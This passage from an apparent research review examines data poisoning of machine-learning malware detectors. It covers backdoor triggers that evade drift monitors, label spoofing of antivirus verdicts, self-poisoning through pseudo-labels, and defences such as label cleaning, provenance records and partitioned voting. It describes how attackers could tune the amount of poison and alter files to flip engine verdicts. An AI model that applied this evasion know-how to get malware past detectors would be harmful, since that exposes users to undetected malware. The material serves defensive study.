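Yang, Lie and Papernot tested how clean-label backdoors affect a classifier that works alongside CADE or Transcendent. Analysts inspect a list of 500 new files, so to succeed, malware must both fool the classifier and stay off that list. The list contains the files with the highest drift scores when CADE is used, or the lowest product of credibility and confidence when Transcendent is used. That product would be 0.27 for the file in the example above.

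| Dataset | Initial training files | Malicious / benign | New files | Share inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodmas (Windows) | 2007 to September 2019 | 4,741 / 17,565 | 6,212 from November 2019 | 8% |
| Androzoo (Android) | 2019 | 4,542 / 40,947 | 4,103 from February 2020 | 12% |

The victim adds the files that the drift detector ranked as most unusual to the training data, then retrains both models once from scratch. The attacker therefore needs poisoned files that look unusual enough to be added, but the malware that later carries the trigger must not stand out enough to be inspected.

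The attacker computes the trigger on a substitute model, which can be a classifier or an autoencoder like CADE's. When the substitute was a classifier, 100 poisoned samples were enough to get all malware with the trigger past the Bodmas classifier. These samples made up about 0.3% of the training set, assuming the researchers balanced the two classes.

Most of that success did not depend on the poison. In the evasion tests, the strongest trigger got all the malware past the Bodmas classifier without any poisoning. The next table compares the two attacks for triggers that the attacker computed on a substitute classifier. The poisoned training sets contained 1,000 poisoned samples for Bodmas and 4,000 for Androzoo.

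| Dataset | Limit on the trigger | Success without poison | Success with poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodmas | Magnitude 0.25 | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Bodmas | Magnitude 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Androzoo | 50 features | 72.1% | 87.8% |
| Androzoo | 500 features | 98.9% | 99.98% |

Poisoning helped most when the trigger was weak. The strong triggers worked almost perfectly without poisoning, so the 100% result is poor evidence of how much damage 100 poisoned samples can do.

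These figures are for the classifier alone. When malware also had to get past CADE, adding more poison sometimes lowered the attack's success rate. Yang, Lie and Papernot report the combined rates only in graphs, but the decline appears in both datasets.

### Why extra poison sometimes backfired

Yang, Lie and Papernot attribute the decline to crowding in the autoencoder's compressed space. The poisoned files carry benign labels, so the contrastive loss pulls them towards the benign centre. The reconstruction error counteracts this, because the autoencoder can reconstruct different files accurately only if it gives them different positions. Space near the benign centre is limited, so as the number of poisoned files grows, the autoencoder learns to place files with the trigger farther out. Malware with the trigger is then also placed farther out, gets a higher drift score and is more likely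 to reach the analysts.

This account fits some of the results. The researchers found the effect especially clear with an autoencoder that compresses each file to eight numbers instead of 128, and with Androzoo, which has more files and features. With the smaller autoencoder on Androzoo, the triggers designed for CADE, which were meant to move malware towards the benign centre, sent files into the most crowded area and did much worse than triggers designed to fool a classifier.

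The measured distances support this explanation less consistently. The table shows the average distance between files with the trigger and the benign centre, for the smallest and largest amounts of poison (100 and 1,000 samples for Bodmas, 500 and 4,000 for Androzoo).

| Dataset | Victim's autoencoder | Trigger from a substitute classifier | Trigger from a small substitute autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
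| Bodmas | 8 numbers | 1.77 → 1.67 | 1.15 → 2.33 |
| Bodmas | 128 numbers | 0.17 → 0.14 | 0.63 → 0.59 |
| Androzoo | 8 numbers | 1.03 → 0.87 | 1.88 → 1.98 |
| Androzoo | 128 numbers | 0.79 → 0.89 | 1.72 → 2.39 |

The distance grew in only four of these eight cases. On Androzoo it grew more with the larger autoencoder, although crowding should be worse in the smaller one. Distances in separately trained autoencoders aren't strictly comparable, so the table doesn't refute the explanation. A more direct test would retrain CADE without the reconstruction error to see whether the decline disappears, but the paper doesn't include one.

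### Why Transcendent behaves differently

In these experiments, Transcendent fitted a linear classifier to the compressed files and measured each file's distance from the decision boundary. A file's distance from the benign centre matters only if it puts the file closer to that boundary.

Suppose benign files lie between 2 and 4 units from the boundary, with their centre at 3, and a trigger moves a malicious file to 10 units on the benign side. CADE is likely to rank the file as highly unusual because it is 7 units from the centre. But by Transcendent's measure it is the least unusual file in the class, because it is farther from the boundary than any benign file, so its credibility is 1 and analysts won't inspect it.

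The evasion tests showed this difference. When the attacker used large triggers computed on a substitute classifier, attack success against CADE fell as the triggers grew, while the same triggers worked better against Transcendent. Success was higher still when Transcendent used the malware classifier's own inner layer instead of an autoencoder. That classifier's training doesn't force benign and malicious files far apart, so the attacker doesn't need to move malware as far.

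However, more poison could also lower the attack's success against Transcendent when it relied on an autoencoder. Yang, Lie and Papernot give the same crowding explanation for both detectors. That explanation would apply to Transcendent if some files moved towards the boundary as they left the benign centre, but the paper doesn't report those distances.

### How an attacker could avoid the effect

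An attacker who knows that too much poison backfires can send less, using the substitute models to estimate how much. The attacker could also design a trigger to fool both the classifier and the drift detector. Yang, Lie and Papernot computed each trigger on only one of the two substitute models, so their results may understate what an adaptive attacker could achieve.

Because the update contained only poison, the crowding may have been worse than in an ordinary month. The experiment also didn't test mislabelled poison or whether the effect would grow or fade over later updates.

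The lower success rate is therefore a side effect of how CADE's autoencoder learns, and an operator can't count on it. Using a larger autoencoder to improve drift detection might remove the effect. The classifier also still passes malware with the trigger, so protection depends on analysts finding that malware among the files they inspect.

### Monitors that compare batches

CADE and Transcendent score individual files. Other drift detectors monitor the whole data stream and signal when the operator should retrain. Many of these compare a recent window of samples with an earlier one, so they miss some kinds of change.

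Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which ones. Suppose the data at time t are a mixture of two distributions P and Q:

D(t) = f(t)P + (1 − f(t))Q

A monitor that compares two adjacent windows of length l misses drift if f(t) = f(t + l) at all times, because both windows then contain the same mixture. For example, suppose a spammer sends a campaign every Monday and an operator compares the latest seven days of email with the previous seven. Each window includes one Monday, so the two look alike even though Monday's mail differs from Tuesday's. The proof assumes unlimited data, but the researchers found the same failure in generated streams of 1,000 samples. Comparing two windows of 100 samples did not reveal the periodic drift, while comparing recent samples with all earlier ones detected it clearly.

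Using several monitors with different windows helps, because a pattern has to fit the blind spots of all of them to go unnoticed. Monitors that test each feature separately also miss changes in how features combine, so they could miss a backdoor trigger made of individually common values. Hinder and colleagues did not test malware, spam or poisoning.

### Scattered poison and false concepts

An attacker can fake a change as well as hide one. Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish two ways of poisoning a stream. In the first, instance-based poisoning, the attacker scatters individual corrupted samples through the data, such as messages with the wrong label. These samples don't usually trigger a false drift alarm, but they can slow or distort the classifier's response to real drift.

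In concept-based poisoning, the attacker's samples form a coherent false concept. A concept is a stable relationship between features and labels, such as a type of spam with its own vocabulary. A false concept can trigger the drift monitor when nothing has really changed, so that the operator retrains the classifier on the attacker's data. During real drift, it can pull the classifier in the opposite direction and cancel out the adaptation.

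### A monitor designed to resist poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk designed a monitor to withstand both kinds of attack. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns a compressed description of its input. Their version has a layer for the features, a hidden layer and a layer for the class label.

The monitor takes in a small batch of 25 to 100 labelled samples and tries to reconstruct each one from the hidden layer. If x is a sample's features, y its label in numerical form, and x̃ and ỹ the reconstructions, the error is

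R = √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σₖ (yₖ − ỹₖ)² )

The monitor averages R over each batch and fits a straight line to the averages from recent batches. The slope of that line is the trend. Average errors of 0.20, 0.21, 0.20 and 0.21 in four successive batches give a slope of 0.002 per batch. If the last error is 0.35 instead, the slope is 0.044.

Next, the monitor applies a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series of values helps predict another. If the earlier trend helps predict the new one, the monitor treats the data as stable. Otherwise it signals drift.

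The network keeps learning from new batches, so poisoned samples could corrupt the monitor. Two additions are meant to prevent this. The first limits how much samples with extreme errors influence each weight update. The second is a model of noise in the network's energy function, the formula that determines how likely each state of the network is. When an input value looks more like noise than normal data, the network switches off that input.

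The researchers tested the monitor on 12 streams of 1 million to 9.6 million samples. Six were artificial, and six contained real data on protein structure, particle physics, laboratory sensors, botnet traffic and network intrusions. None contained malware files or email. For scattered poisoning, the researchers gave 5% to 25% of the samples a random wrong label. For concept-based poisoning, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 samples each. Both attacks were availability poisoning. The classifier adapted throughout the stream.

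The paper's robustness measure compares the classifier's performance with and without poison. The published formula gives the share of performance lost, but the paper treats higher values as better, so the figures presumably show the share retained. The table gives the results for the two network security streams, which are the closest to malware detection.

| Stream | Poisoning | Best of five existing monitors | Robust monitor |
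|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | Scattered | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Botnet traffic | False concepts | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Network intrusions | Scattered | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Network intrusions | False concepts | 0.47 | 0.76 |

The robust monitor scored highest on all 12 streams under both kinds of attack. False concepts did more damage than scattered poison even though they involved far fewer samples. In a stream of a million samples, 100 false concepts of 250 samples each make up about 2.5% of the data.

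The researchers also tested the two additions separately, averaging the results over fully and partly labelled streams. Against false concepts in the network intrusion data, the monitor scored 0.26 with neither addition, 0.53 with the limit on extreme errors, 0.62 with the noise model and 0.72 with both. The limit on extreme errors helped more against scattered poison. These figures come from the 2020 version of the paper. ML Anthology, a publication index, lists a correction to the journal version from 2024.

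### Could it reject a convincing false concept?

The false concepts in these tests each contained only 250 samples from a data generator, enough to fill three to ten batches, and the researchers did not design them to imitate the stream's upcoming drift. The monitor may have resisted them because they were brief or looked like noise. The tests don't show how it would handle a false concept that lasted as long as a real one and had the same features and labels. If the two were identical, no method that examines only the samples could tell them apart, as explained in the previous section.

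A monitor that ignores an attacker's false concept of 250 coherent samples may also ignore a new malware family, which might contribute only 200 samples in its first month. Korycki and Krawczyk judged the monitors by the classifier's overall performance, which would barely change if it missed one small family in a stream of a million samples.

Targeted poisoning is a different problem because the attacker doesn't need to cause a drift alarm. Suppose the average reconstruction error is 0.200 and one sample in a batch of 100 is poison with an error of 0.600. The batch average rises to only 0.204, which is well within normal variation, so the monitor wouldn't raise an alarm. The two additions protect only the monitor's own training, so the classifier could still learn from the poisoned sample.

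## Does checking labels keep poison out?

Checking labels can expose poison that filters and drift monitors miss, because the check doesn't depend on how unusual a sample looks. If a copy of a spying program enters the training data as "benign", anyone who works out what the program does can correct the label. But the check can't catch poison that is correctly labelled, and it is unreliable if the attacker can influence the source of the labels. Detectors get their labels from analysts, antivirus engines or their own predictions, and all three have weaknesses.

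### Analysts

An analyst will usually notice a false label, but clean-label poison can move a detector's boundary without one. Suppose a detector gives each app a score and flags it if the score is closer to the malware average than to the benign average. The training data contain 100 benign apps that average 2, and malware that averages 10. The boundary is 6, so the detector flags an attacker's program that scores 7. The attacker then submits 50 harmless apps that score 9, and analysts correctly label them benign:

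new benign average = (100 × 2 + 50 × 9) / 150 ≈ 4.33

new boundary = (4.33 + 10) / 2 ≈ 7.17

The detector now lets the program through, although every label is correct. Chen and colleagues warned of this risk. They expected correctly labelled samples to shift the detector's decision boundary slowly, but did not test this.

In active learning, attackers may also exploit the human labellers and the way the algorithm chooses samples for them, a problem that Miller and colleagues raised in *Adversarial Active Learning* (2014). For example, an attacker could submit many files that the algorithm finds highly uncertain, leaving analysts less time for genuine new malware. If such files took up 150 of 200 monthly labels, the detector would have to keep up with drift using the other 50.

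An attacker's files can crowd out useful samples when labels are limited. Chen and colleagues' experiments with monthly updates, which involved no poisoning, give a rough idea of the damage. On Android apps from 2012 to 2018, their detector missed 9.4% of malware with 200 labels a month and 15.2% with 50. On apps from 2019 to 2021, it missed about 27.7% with either budget. The damage could therefore be large or negligible, not counting any harm from training on the attacker's files.

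Wrong labels can enter this process too. *Trust Under Siege* (Lan, Demetrio and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study of availability poisoning by McFadden and colleagues, who put false labels into active learning for Android malware.

### False antivirus labels on Android apps

Lan and colleagues showed that an outsider can manipulate antivirus verdicts, an attack they call label spoofing. The attacker adds a small piece of known malicious material to a harmless app. The material does nothing when the app runs, but antivirus engines recognise it and flag the app as malicious. Common malware classifiers ignore the part of the app that contains the material, so when trained on these verdicts they learn to associate an ordinary app's features with malware.

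The researchers uploaded 160 altered apps to VirusTotal. Every app was flagged, by an average of 13 of 62 engines, enough for a malware label under many common rules. They also uploaded 20,284 apps that they had unpacked and rebuilt without adding anything malicious, and no engine flagged any of them. To avoid contaminating public data, they had the 160 apps deleted and simulated the rest of the attack.

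The simulation used classifiers trained once on about 33,000 apps, half of them malware, without keeping the data in time order. The availability attack relabelled benign training apps as malicious. With the detection threshold set to allow false alarms on 0.1% of benign apps, relabelling 328 apps (1% of the training set) cut the share of malware that a neural network caught from 55% to 43%. The share caught by a model built from decision trees barely changed, from 85% to 84%.

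The targeted attack was meant to make a detector flag the genuine TikTok app. The researchers added slightly altered copies of TikTok's features, labelled as malware, to the training data. The table shows how often the detector then flagged the genuine app, over ten random splits of the data. The last three columns give the number of copies and the false alarm rate that the threshold allowed.

| Features and classifier | 5 copies, 1% | 5 copies, 0.1% | 100 copies, 0.1% |
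|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, linear | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Drebin, decision trees | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Drebin, neural network | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| MaMaDroid, random forest | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| MalScan, random forest | 100% | 80% | 100% |

Five copies are only 0.015% of the training set. The attack was much less reliable against the Drebin classifiers when the threshold was tightened from a 1% false alarm rate to 0.1%. At that setting it never worked against the linear classifier, even with 1,000 copies. But the stricter threshold also reduced the share of malware that the linear classifier caught without poisoning, from 92.5% to 57.0%. The results at 0.1% are probably more realistic, because a 1% rate means 10,000 false alarms per million harmless apps, which is high for a deployed detector, but they come from a single target app.

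Lan and colleagues tested one defence, Deep k-NN, which looks for samples whose labels differ from those of their nearest neighbours. Against 100 copies, it had almost no effect at the 1% setting. At 0.1%, checking 11 neighbours stopped the attack on three of the five classifiers, but the share of malware caught fell from 87% to 69% for the Drebin decision trees, from 56% to 9% for MaMaDroid and from 63% to 13% for MalScan. Against the neural network, the attack succeeded in 80% of runs with the defence and 30% without it.

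The researchers attribute the poor results to the copies being one another's neighbours and sharing the same false label. If so, the defence might do better against a smaller attack. With five copies, at most four of each copy's 11 neighbours are poisoned, and the false label stands out if most of the other seven are benign. The paper gives no results for the defence against five copies.

### False labels in both directions on Windows

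Label spoofing on Android can get a harmless app blocked, but it doesn't help malware pass. Yang, Wang and colleagues extended the attack to Windows programs, where it can do both. Antivirus engines often rely on specific byte patterns, while machine-learning detectors tend to use broader properties of a file. A small change can therefore reverse an engine's verdict while barely affecting the properties the detector uses. If the altered file and its variants enter the training data, the detector learns the wrong label for the original too.

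The researchers first tried to change the verdicts of 13 engines separately. They got malware labelled benign 91% of the time on average, and at least 83% of the time for every engine. Making benign files look malicious worked on ten of the engines, with an average success rate of 86%.

They then combined the changes for all the engines in single files and used the engines' verdicts as labels to train eight detectors. A file counted as benign only if all 13 engines agreed. After one retraining with about 100 poisoned copies per target, the detectors passed 96.7% of the target malware and flagged 87.5% of the target benign programs. With labels from Microsoft Defender alone, the figures were 98.4% and 97.5%, so requiring 13 engines to agree made little difference to how much malware got through.

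Agreement among the 13 engines would be strong evidence if their errors were random and independent. If each had a 10% chance of missing a malicious file, all 13 would miss it only once in ten trillion cases. But an attacker can submit a file, see which engines still flag it and change it again. If success on one engine were independent of success on another, an attacker could get about 28% of malware files past all 13, based on multiplying the separate success rates.

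Labelling a file benign only if no antivirus engine flags it also makes it easier to get harmless software labelled malicious, because one false alarm is enough. Requiring several engines to flag a file before it counts as malware reduces that risk. Operators can leave out files that have some flags but too few to count as malware, as *TESSERACT* did, but this may also exclude new malware that few engines recognise yet.

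Yang, Wang and colleagues submitted 30 altered benign files and 30 altered malicious ones to the real VirusTotal. The benign files went from no detections to an average of 25.9, well above the threshold of about ten that many dataset builders use. The malicious files went from 52.4 detections to 29.4, so they would still have been labelled malware. The researchers estimate that adapting the files to all of VirusTotal's roughly 70 engines would require only small changes, but they did not demonstrate this. For an attacker who wants malware to pass, the demonstrated risk is therefore to detectors trained on the verdicts of one or a few engines, such as those trained on a widely used Microsoft dataset that takes its labels from a single vendor.

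### Detectors that poison themselves

Pseudo-labels avoid the cost of analysts and the reliance on antivirus engines. But they come from the same detector that needs updating, so they are most likely to be wrong for the samples it most needs to be trained on.

*DroidEvolver* (2019) describes an Android detector that updates itself without true labels. The detector takes a weighted vote of five models and uses the result as the label, according to *MORPH*, a 2024 conference poster by Alam, Fieblinger and colleagues. It treats models that deviate from the vote as out of date and updates them.

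Training a detector on its own labels looked more reliable in the original tests than it was. In *Investigating Labelless Drift Adaptation for Malware Detection*, Kan, Pendlebury and colleagues (2021) removed sources of bias from the evaluation, including, according to *ADAPT*, an unrealistic proportion of malware in the data. The detector's performance then declined rapidly as it trained on its own mistakes, even though no attacker was involved.

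Self-poisoning can happen even when nearly all the pseudo-labels are correct. Suppose a month's data include 900 benign apps, 80 malicious ones from known families and 20 from a new family. The detector labels the first 980 correctly but labels the new family benign with high confidence. Only 2% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, but they include every example of the new family. Retraining on these labels reinforces the error, so the detector will probably mislabel the family again the next month. As in targeted poisoning, one family goes undetected while overall accuracy stays high.

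Kan and colleagues developed a sturdier version, DroidEvolver++, and recommended updating only on high-quality pseudo-labels. They concluded that pseudo-labelling was still promising but that feedback loops could be catastrophic. In later tests in the full *MORPH* paper (2024), letting DroidEvolver++ update on its own labels lowered its F1 score by 2.65% compared with not updating it at all.

### ADAPT's safeguards

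*ADAPT* introduces a method with several protections against self-poisoning. Each month, the current model labels the new samples about which it is sufficiently confident, using separate thresholds for malware and benign files. The thresholds follow the model's average confidence in each class:

new threshold = λ × average confidence + (1 − λ) × base threshold

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far the threshold moves. For one of the models, the researchers chose base thresholds of 0.70 for malware and 0.97 for benign apps. If λ is 0.5 and the average confidence is 0.80 for malware and 0.99 for benign apps, the new thresholds are 0.75 and 0.98. An app scored 78% likely to be malicious is then labelled malware, but one scored 95% likely to be benign stays unlabelled. The high benign threshold makes it harder for missed malware to enter the training data as benign.

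The method also creates artificial samples by replacing some of a file's features with values from other files of the same class. It keeps these samples only if the current model gives them the expected label. It then uses mixup, which trains the model on blends of two samples and their labels, to make the model less overconfident. Each update includes the original data with their true labels. The method discards pseudo-labels from earlier months, although they still influence the model that labels the next batch.

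The table shows average F1 scores over a series of updates without poisoning. The updates were monthly except for the PDF files. The figures for a fixed model, *ADAPT* and true labels all use XGBoost, a type of decision-tree model.

| Test data | Fixed model | DroidEvolver++ | *ADAPT* | Retrained on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2020–2021 | 44.9% | 34.7% | 57.1% | 68.3% |
| Android, 2013–2018 | 66.5% | 42.3% | 73.2% | 85.5% |
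| Windows, 2020 | 99.2% | 90.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| Windows, 2018 | 92.3% | 76.9% | 93.5% | 93.1% |
| PDF, 2012 | 97.9% | 60.8% | 98.6% | 99.2% |

On these datasets, DroidEvolver++ did worse than a model that was never updated. *ADAPT* did better than that model every time, but on Android it stayed more than ten points behind retraining on true labels. A small number of true labels helped more than any of *ADAPT*'s safeguards. On the 2020–2021 Android data, labelling the 50 most uncertain apps each month raised the F1 score to 81.3%, and adding the safeguards raised it only to 81.7%.

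The safeguards work better against accidental labelling errors than deliberate ones. The low malware threshold lets in many harmless apps mislabelled as malware, and on the older Android data it helped raise the false alarm rate from 0.97% to 2.26%. The researchers consider this acceptable because the makers of benign apps have no reason to evade detection. But an attacker who wants a competitor's app blocked has a reason to submit harmless apps that look somewhat malicious, and those apps need only pass the lower threshold. The check on artificial samples relies on the current model, so it offers little protection once that model has learned the attacker's labels.

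*ADAPT* acknowledges that poisoned samples could make the method reinforce its mistakes. It calls defence against targeted poisoning an open challenge and does not test it.

Li and Bertino (2025), in *LFreeDA*, raise another concern about self-training in general. The model that assigns the pseudo-labels has learned only from older data, and its predictions reflect that data. An attacker who knows how that model behaves could predict which files it will mislabel.

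### Cleaning up wrong labels

Some methods search a training set for wrong labels without an analyst checking every file. *Differential Training* (2021) describes one for Android malware. The method records how two identical neural networks respond to each sample during training, then uses outlier detection to find samples that are probably mislabelled. It found a large share of the wrong labels at several rates of mislabelling and improved three malware detectors.

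Comparing a file's label with those of its nearest neighbours works best when errors are scattered. Suppose 3.7% of the labels in a training set are wrong, which was the overall poisoning rate in the largest attack by Yang, Wang and colleagues. If the errors are random, the chance that at least six of a file's ten nearest neighbours also have wrong labels is less than one in a million, so a file with a wrong label will nearly always disagree with its neighbours. But if the same 3.7% consists of 100 near-identical copies of each of a few dozen targets, all ten neighbours of a copy may have the same wrong label.

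Label errors can also form groups without an attacker. *Mitigating emergent malware label noise in DNN-based Android malware* examines the errors that arise when VirusTotal's engines overlook new malware. It found that MalWhiteout, a leading cleaning method, reduces random label errors well but does worse on these. The paper's own tool, MalCleanse, treats samples as mislabelled when a model is highly uncertain about them, and it removed more of the errors.

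Active learning picks the same kind of uncertain samples for labelling, so an operator who discards them may lose correctly labelled examples of a new malware family. MalCleanse could also miss a targeted attack that uses many consistent copies, since a model may become confident about them. The experiments covered naturally occurring errors, so they don't show whether MalCleanse would catch such an attack.

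MORSE, a method for training on noisy malware labels, was designed for a single training run. *ADAPT* modified it for repeated updates and used it as a comparison. On the older Android data, the modified version had an F1 score of 75.3%, compared with 57.0% for a fixed neural network. On the newer data, it barely improved the score, from 40.9% to 41.2%, and raised the false alarm rate from 0.57% to 4.50%. MORSE's artificial samples may be part of the problem, since strong changes can push a sample across the boundary between classes, and such errors can accumulate over repeated updates.

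*On Defending Against Label Flipping Attacks on Malware Detection Systems* (Taheri, Javidan and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who chooses which labels to reverse so as to cause the most damage. One defence starts from samples whose labels are probably right and spreads those labels to similar samples. Another uses clustering and a validation set to find and correct false labels. On three standard Android datasets, the defences improved accuracy by up to 19% over an earlier method based on nearest neighbours. The attack was availability poisoning, and overall accuracy is weak evidence of whether a defence would correct the labels around one chosen file.

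### Recording where samples come from

Yang, Wang and colleagues recommend that operators limit near-identical files, record the source of each sample, keep public uploads separate from trusted collections and check disputed labels by other means. They did not measure how well any of these controls work against their attack, and they leave tests of source checks, duplicate filtering, later rescanning and manual review to future work.

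With source records, an operator could give anonymous uploads less weight, or require stronger evidence before training on them. But new malware often arrives through public platforms, so excluding those uploads would make the detector slower to adapt. Taheri and colleagues mention an earlier method that uses such records to find and remove manipulated data in networks of connected devices, but note that the method can't correct the labels.

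Digital signatures provide some of this information for Android apps. Altering an app invalidates the developer's signature, so the attacker has to sign the altered copy with a different key. Lan and colleagues suggest that antivirus companies could keep lists of legitimate signatures. An operator could likewise refuse to train on a supposed copy of TikTok that TikTok's developer had not signed. This would protect well-known apps better than new ones from unfamiliar developers.

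### Limiting near-duplicates

A cap of five similar files would not be enough by itself. The Windows attack succeeded more than half the time with five copies per target, and the attack in the Android experiment usually succeeded with five copies when the threshold allowed 1% false alarms.

A cap might work better combined with a neighbour check. If only five copies can enter the training data, most of the 11 nearest neighbours of each copy will be other files, whose labels may contradict the false one. The published experiments did not test this combination. A cap would also limit honest data, because malware families consist of closely related files. If an operator kept only five examples of a new family, the detector might not learn to recognise it. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest reducing the weight of similar files instead, which would keep more of the variety among them.

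### Waiting and scanning again

Antivirus verdicts on new files take time to settle, so rescanning can correct an early "benign" verdict on real malware, including malware altered to evade current engines. It is less likely to correct a false "malicious" verdict from label spoofing, because the material added to the file is known malware and the engines will probably keep detecting it. Lan and colleagues point out that the number of detections their apps received is in a range that is normally stable over time.

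Waiting for verdicts to settle also leaves users exposed. Suppose the attackers behind a new family release 200 files a month, and the detector misses all of them until it receives correct labels. A one-month delay lets through 200 files, and a one-year delay lets through 2,400. *ADAPT* uses a similar running total of missed malware, called absolute exposure, to compare detectors. It proposes using pseudo-labels until true labels arrive, but this carries some risk of self-poisoning.

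Delaying only suspicious files would slow the detector's learning less than delaying every file. An operator could train immediately on files from trusted sources and hold back public uploads with conflicting verdicts. The detector would still be much slower to learn a new family that arrived mainly through public uploads.

### Running disputed files in a sandbox

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an operator can run a file and observe what it does. This could reveal that an app labelled as malware is harmless, because the malicious material in it never runs, or that a file labelled benign is working malware. But a poisoned file only has to enter the training data, so it doesn't have to work. If a file fails to run, the operator can't confirm its label this way and may do better to leave it out of the training data.

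Sandboxes are too slow to test every file, so the operator has to choose which ones to test. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest testing files on which engines disagree, files close to the labelling threshold and files whose label suddenly changes. Their VirusTotal results suggest that disagreement could be a useful signal. The altered files averaged 26 to 29 detections, compared with 52 for the original malware and none for the original benign programs. But new malware may also get only a moderate number of detections at first, and they did not measure how many ordinary files would need testing.

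Checking files at random would rarely catch a small attack. If analysts checked 200 of the roughly 33,000 training apps in the Android experiment, they would have about a 3% chance of finding at least one of five poisoned copies. With 100 copies, the chance would be about 45%.

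## Can training limit the harm from poison that gets through?

Some poison will get past any filter or label check, so researchers have also looked for training methods that prevent a few bad samples from deciding a verdict. The best-understood methods train many models on different parts of the data and combine their votes. This can give a provable guarantee that a limited number of poisoned samples, or poison from a limited period, will not change the verdict on a particular file. The same guarantee applies to genuine samples, so a detector that resists a few poisoned files may also be slow to learn from the first few files of a new malware family.

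### Deep Partition Aggregation

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (DPA; Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts. A fixed hash function turns each sample's contents into a number, and the remainder after dividing that number by k determines the sample's part. The operator trains one model on each part and labels each new file with the models' most common prediction.

The rule assigns each sample to a part based on that sample alone, so adding a sample changes only one part. Training also has to be repeatable, or a model could change its vote even when its data had not changed. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the samples in each part and fix the random seed.

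Suppose a models choose the leading label and b choose the other. One poisoned sample affects one model, so at worst it moves one vote from the leader to its rival, which shrinks the lead by two. After m poisoned samples,

lead ≥ a − b − 2m

The verdict stands if the lead is above zero, or if it is exactly zero and ties go to the leading label. The number of poisoned samples that the verdict is certain to withstand, called its certificate, is therefore

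certificate = ⌊(a − b − t) / 2⌋

where t is 0 if a tie goes to the leading label and 1 if it doesn't. The brackets mean rounding down.

If 40 of 50 models call a file malicious and 10 call it benign, 15 poisoned samples could flip 15 votes and produce a 25–25 tie. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the lower-numbered label. If benign is 0 and malicious is 1, the tied file passes as benign, so the malicious verdict is certified against ⌊(40 − 10 − 1)/2⌋ = 14 poisoned samples. With the labels numbered the other way round, it is certified against 15. Even a unanimous vote of 50 models can't be certified against more than 25.

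The guarantee doesn't depend on what the poison looks like, so it covers wrong labels, clean-label poisoning and adaptive attackers. If the training set already contains up to 14 poisoned samples, a 40–10 vote also proves that the clean data would have led to the same verdict. That verdict can still be wrong for reasons other than poison.

*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that DPA protects against backdoors under the extra assumption that the trigger would not work without the poison. The strongest triggers in the tests by Yang, Lie and Papernot worked without any poisoning, so a vote certificate would not protect against them.

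### The cost of dividing the data

Each model trains on only a small part of the data, so it makes more mistakes, and voting corrects many but not all of them. Levine and Feizi measured the resulting loss of accuracy on three image datasets, with one training run and no drift. The last column gives the number of added or removed training images that at least half of the test images could withstand and still be labelled correctly.

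| Images | Parts | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the training data into more parts raises the largest possible certificate, but on the photographs and traffic signs it weakened the models so much that the typical certificate shrank. Accuracy can fall sharply when each model sees few samples of a class. The 39,209 traffic sign training images cover 43 kinds of sign, so each of 50 models trained on about 18 images of each kind. With 100 models, each trained on about nine, and the vote's accuracy fell by 33 percentage points.

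A new malware family may have far fewer samples than that. If 20 files from a new family enter the training data of a 50-model detector, they reach at most 20 models. If a model has to train on at least one of these files to recognise the family, at least 30 models will vote benign, and the detector will pass the whole family even without an attack. With a 30–20 vote, this wrong verdict would still receive a certificate of four or five.

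This follows from the proof, which holds for any added sample. If 14 poisoned files can't change a verdict, 14 correctly labelled files from the family can't change it either.

Levine and Feizi also developed a version that loses much less accuracy. Each model learns from all the files without their labels, and from the labels in its own part. With 400 parts, the vote on traffic signs was 95.8% accurate, and for half of the images it could withstand 176 changed labels. But this guarantee assumes that the attacker only changes labels, while someone who poisons a malware detector through a public platform uploads files.

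Other work strengthens the certificates or extends them to more kinds of attack. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each sample in several models to strengthen the guarantee. *BagFlip* covers attackers who also alter the file being inspected, as in a backdoor attack, and its tests include malware data. There may be little room to improve DPA itself. Wang and colleagues show that, if the Lethal Dose Conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient learner comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

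### Five models against 100 copies

Yang, Wang and colleagues also tried DPA against their 60-target attack, with about 100 mislabelled copies per target and a single retraining on files that were not in time order. With labels from 13 antivirus engines, DPA reduced the average attack success rate from 92.08% to 86.38%. With labels from Microsoft Defender, it fell from 97.92% to 88.88%. (The eight detectors' own results average 86.6% and 90.4%.)

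The researchers split the training data into only five parts. Even a unanimous vote of five models is certified to withstand only two poisoned files, so DPA offered no guarantee against 100 copies of a target. Assigning files to parts by a hash of their contents would put about 20 copies in each part. Every model would then train on a fifth of the clean data and a fifth of the poison. The poisoning rate would be the same as without the defence, so a large improvement would have been surprising.

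It is also unclear what the published figure measures. The paper describes it as an average over five subsets, but a vote of five models gives one verdict per target.

The test shows little about larger ensembles. Certifying a verdict against 100 copies takes at least 200 models that all agree. The training set had about 168,700 clean files, so each model would get about 840 of them instead of 33,700, and the test doesn't show how well detectors would work with so few. A smaller ensemble might resist more poison than its certificate guarantees. With 50 parts, each model would train on about two copies of each target, which may or may not be enough to change its vote.

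An operator could also change the rule that divides the data. Levine and Feizi allow any fixed function of the sample, so the operator could use one that tends to put similar files in the same part. If all 100 copies of a target landed in one part, they could change only one vote. But members of a new malware family would also tend to land together, and then only one model would learn to recognise them. Yang, Wang and colleagues did not test this.

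### Limiting when poison can act

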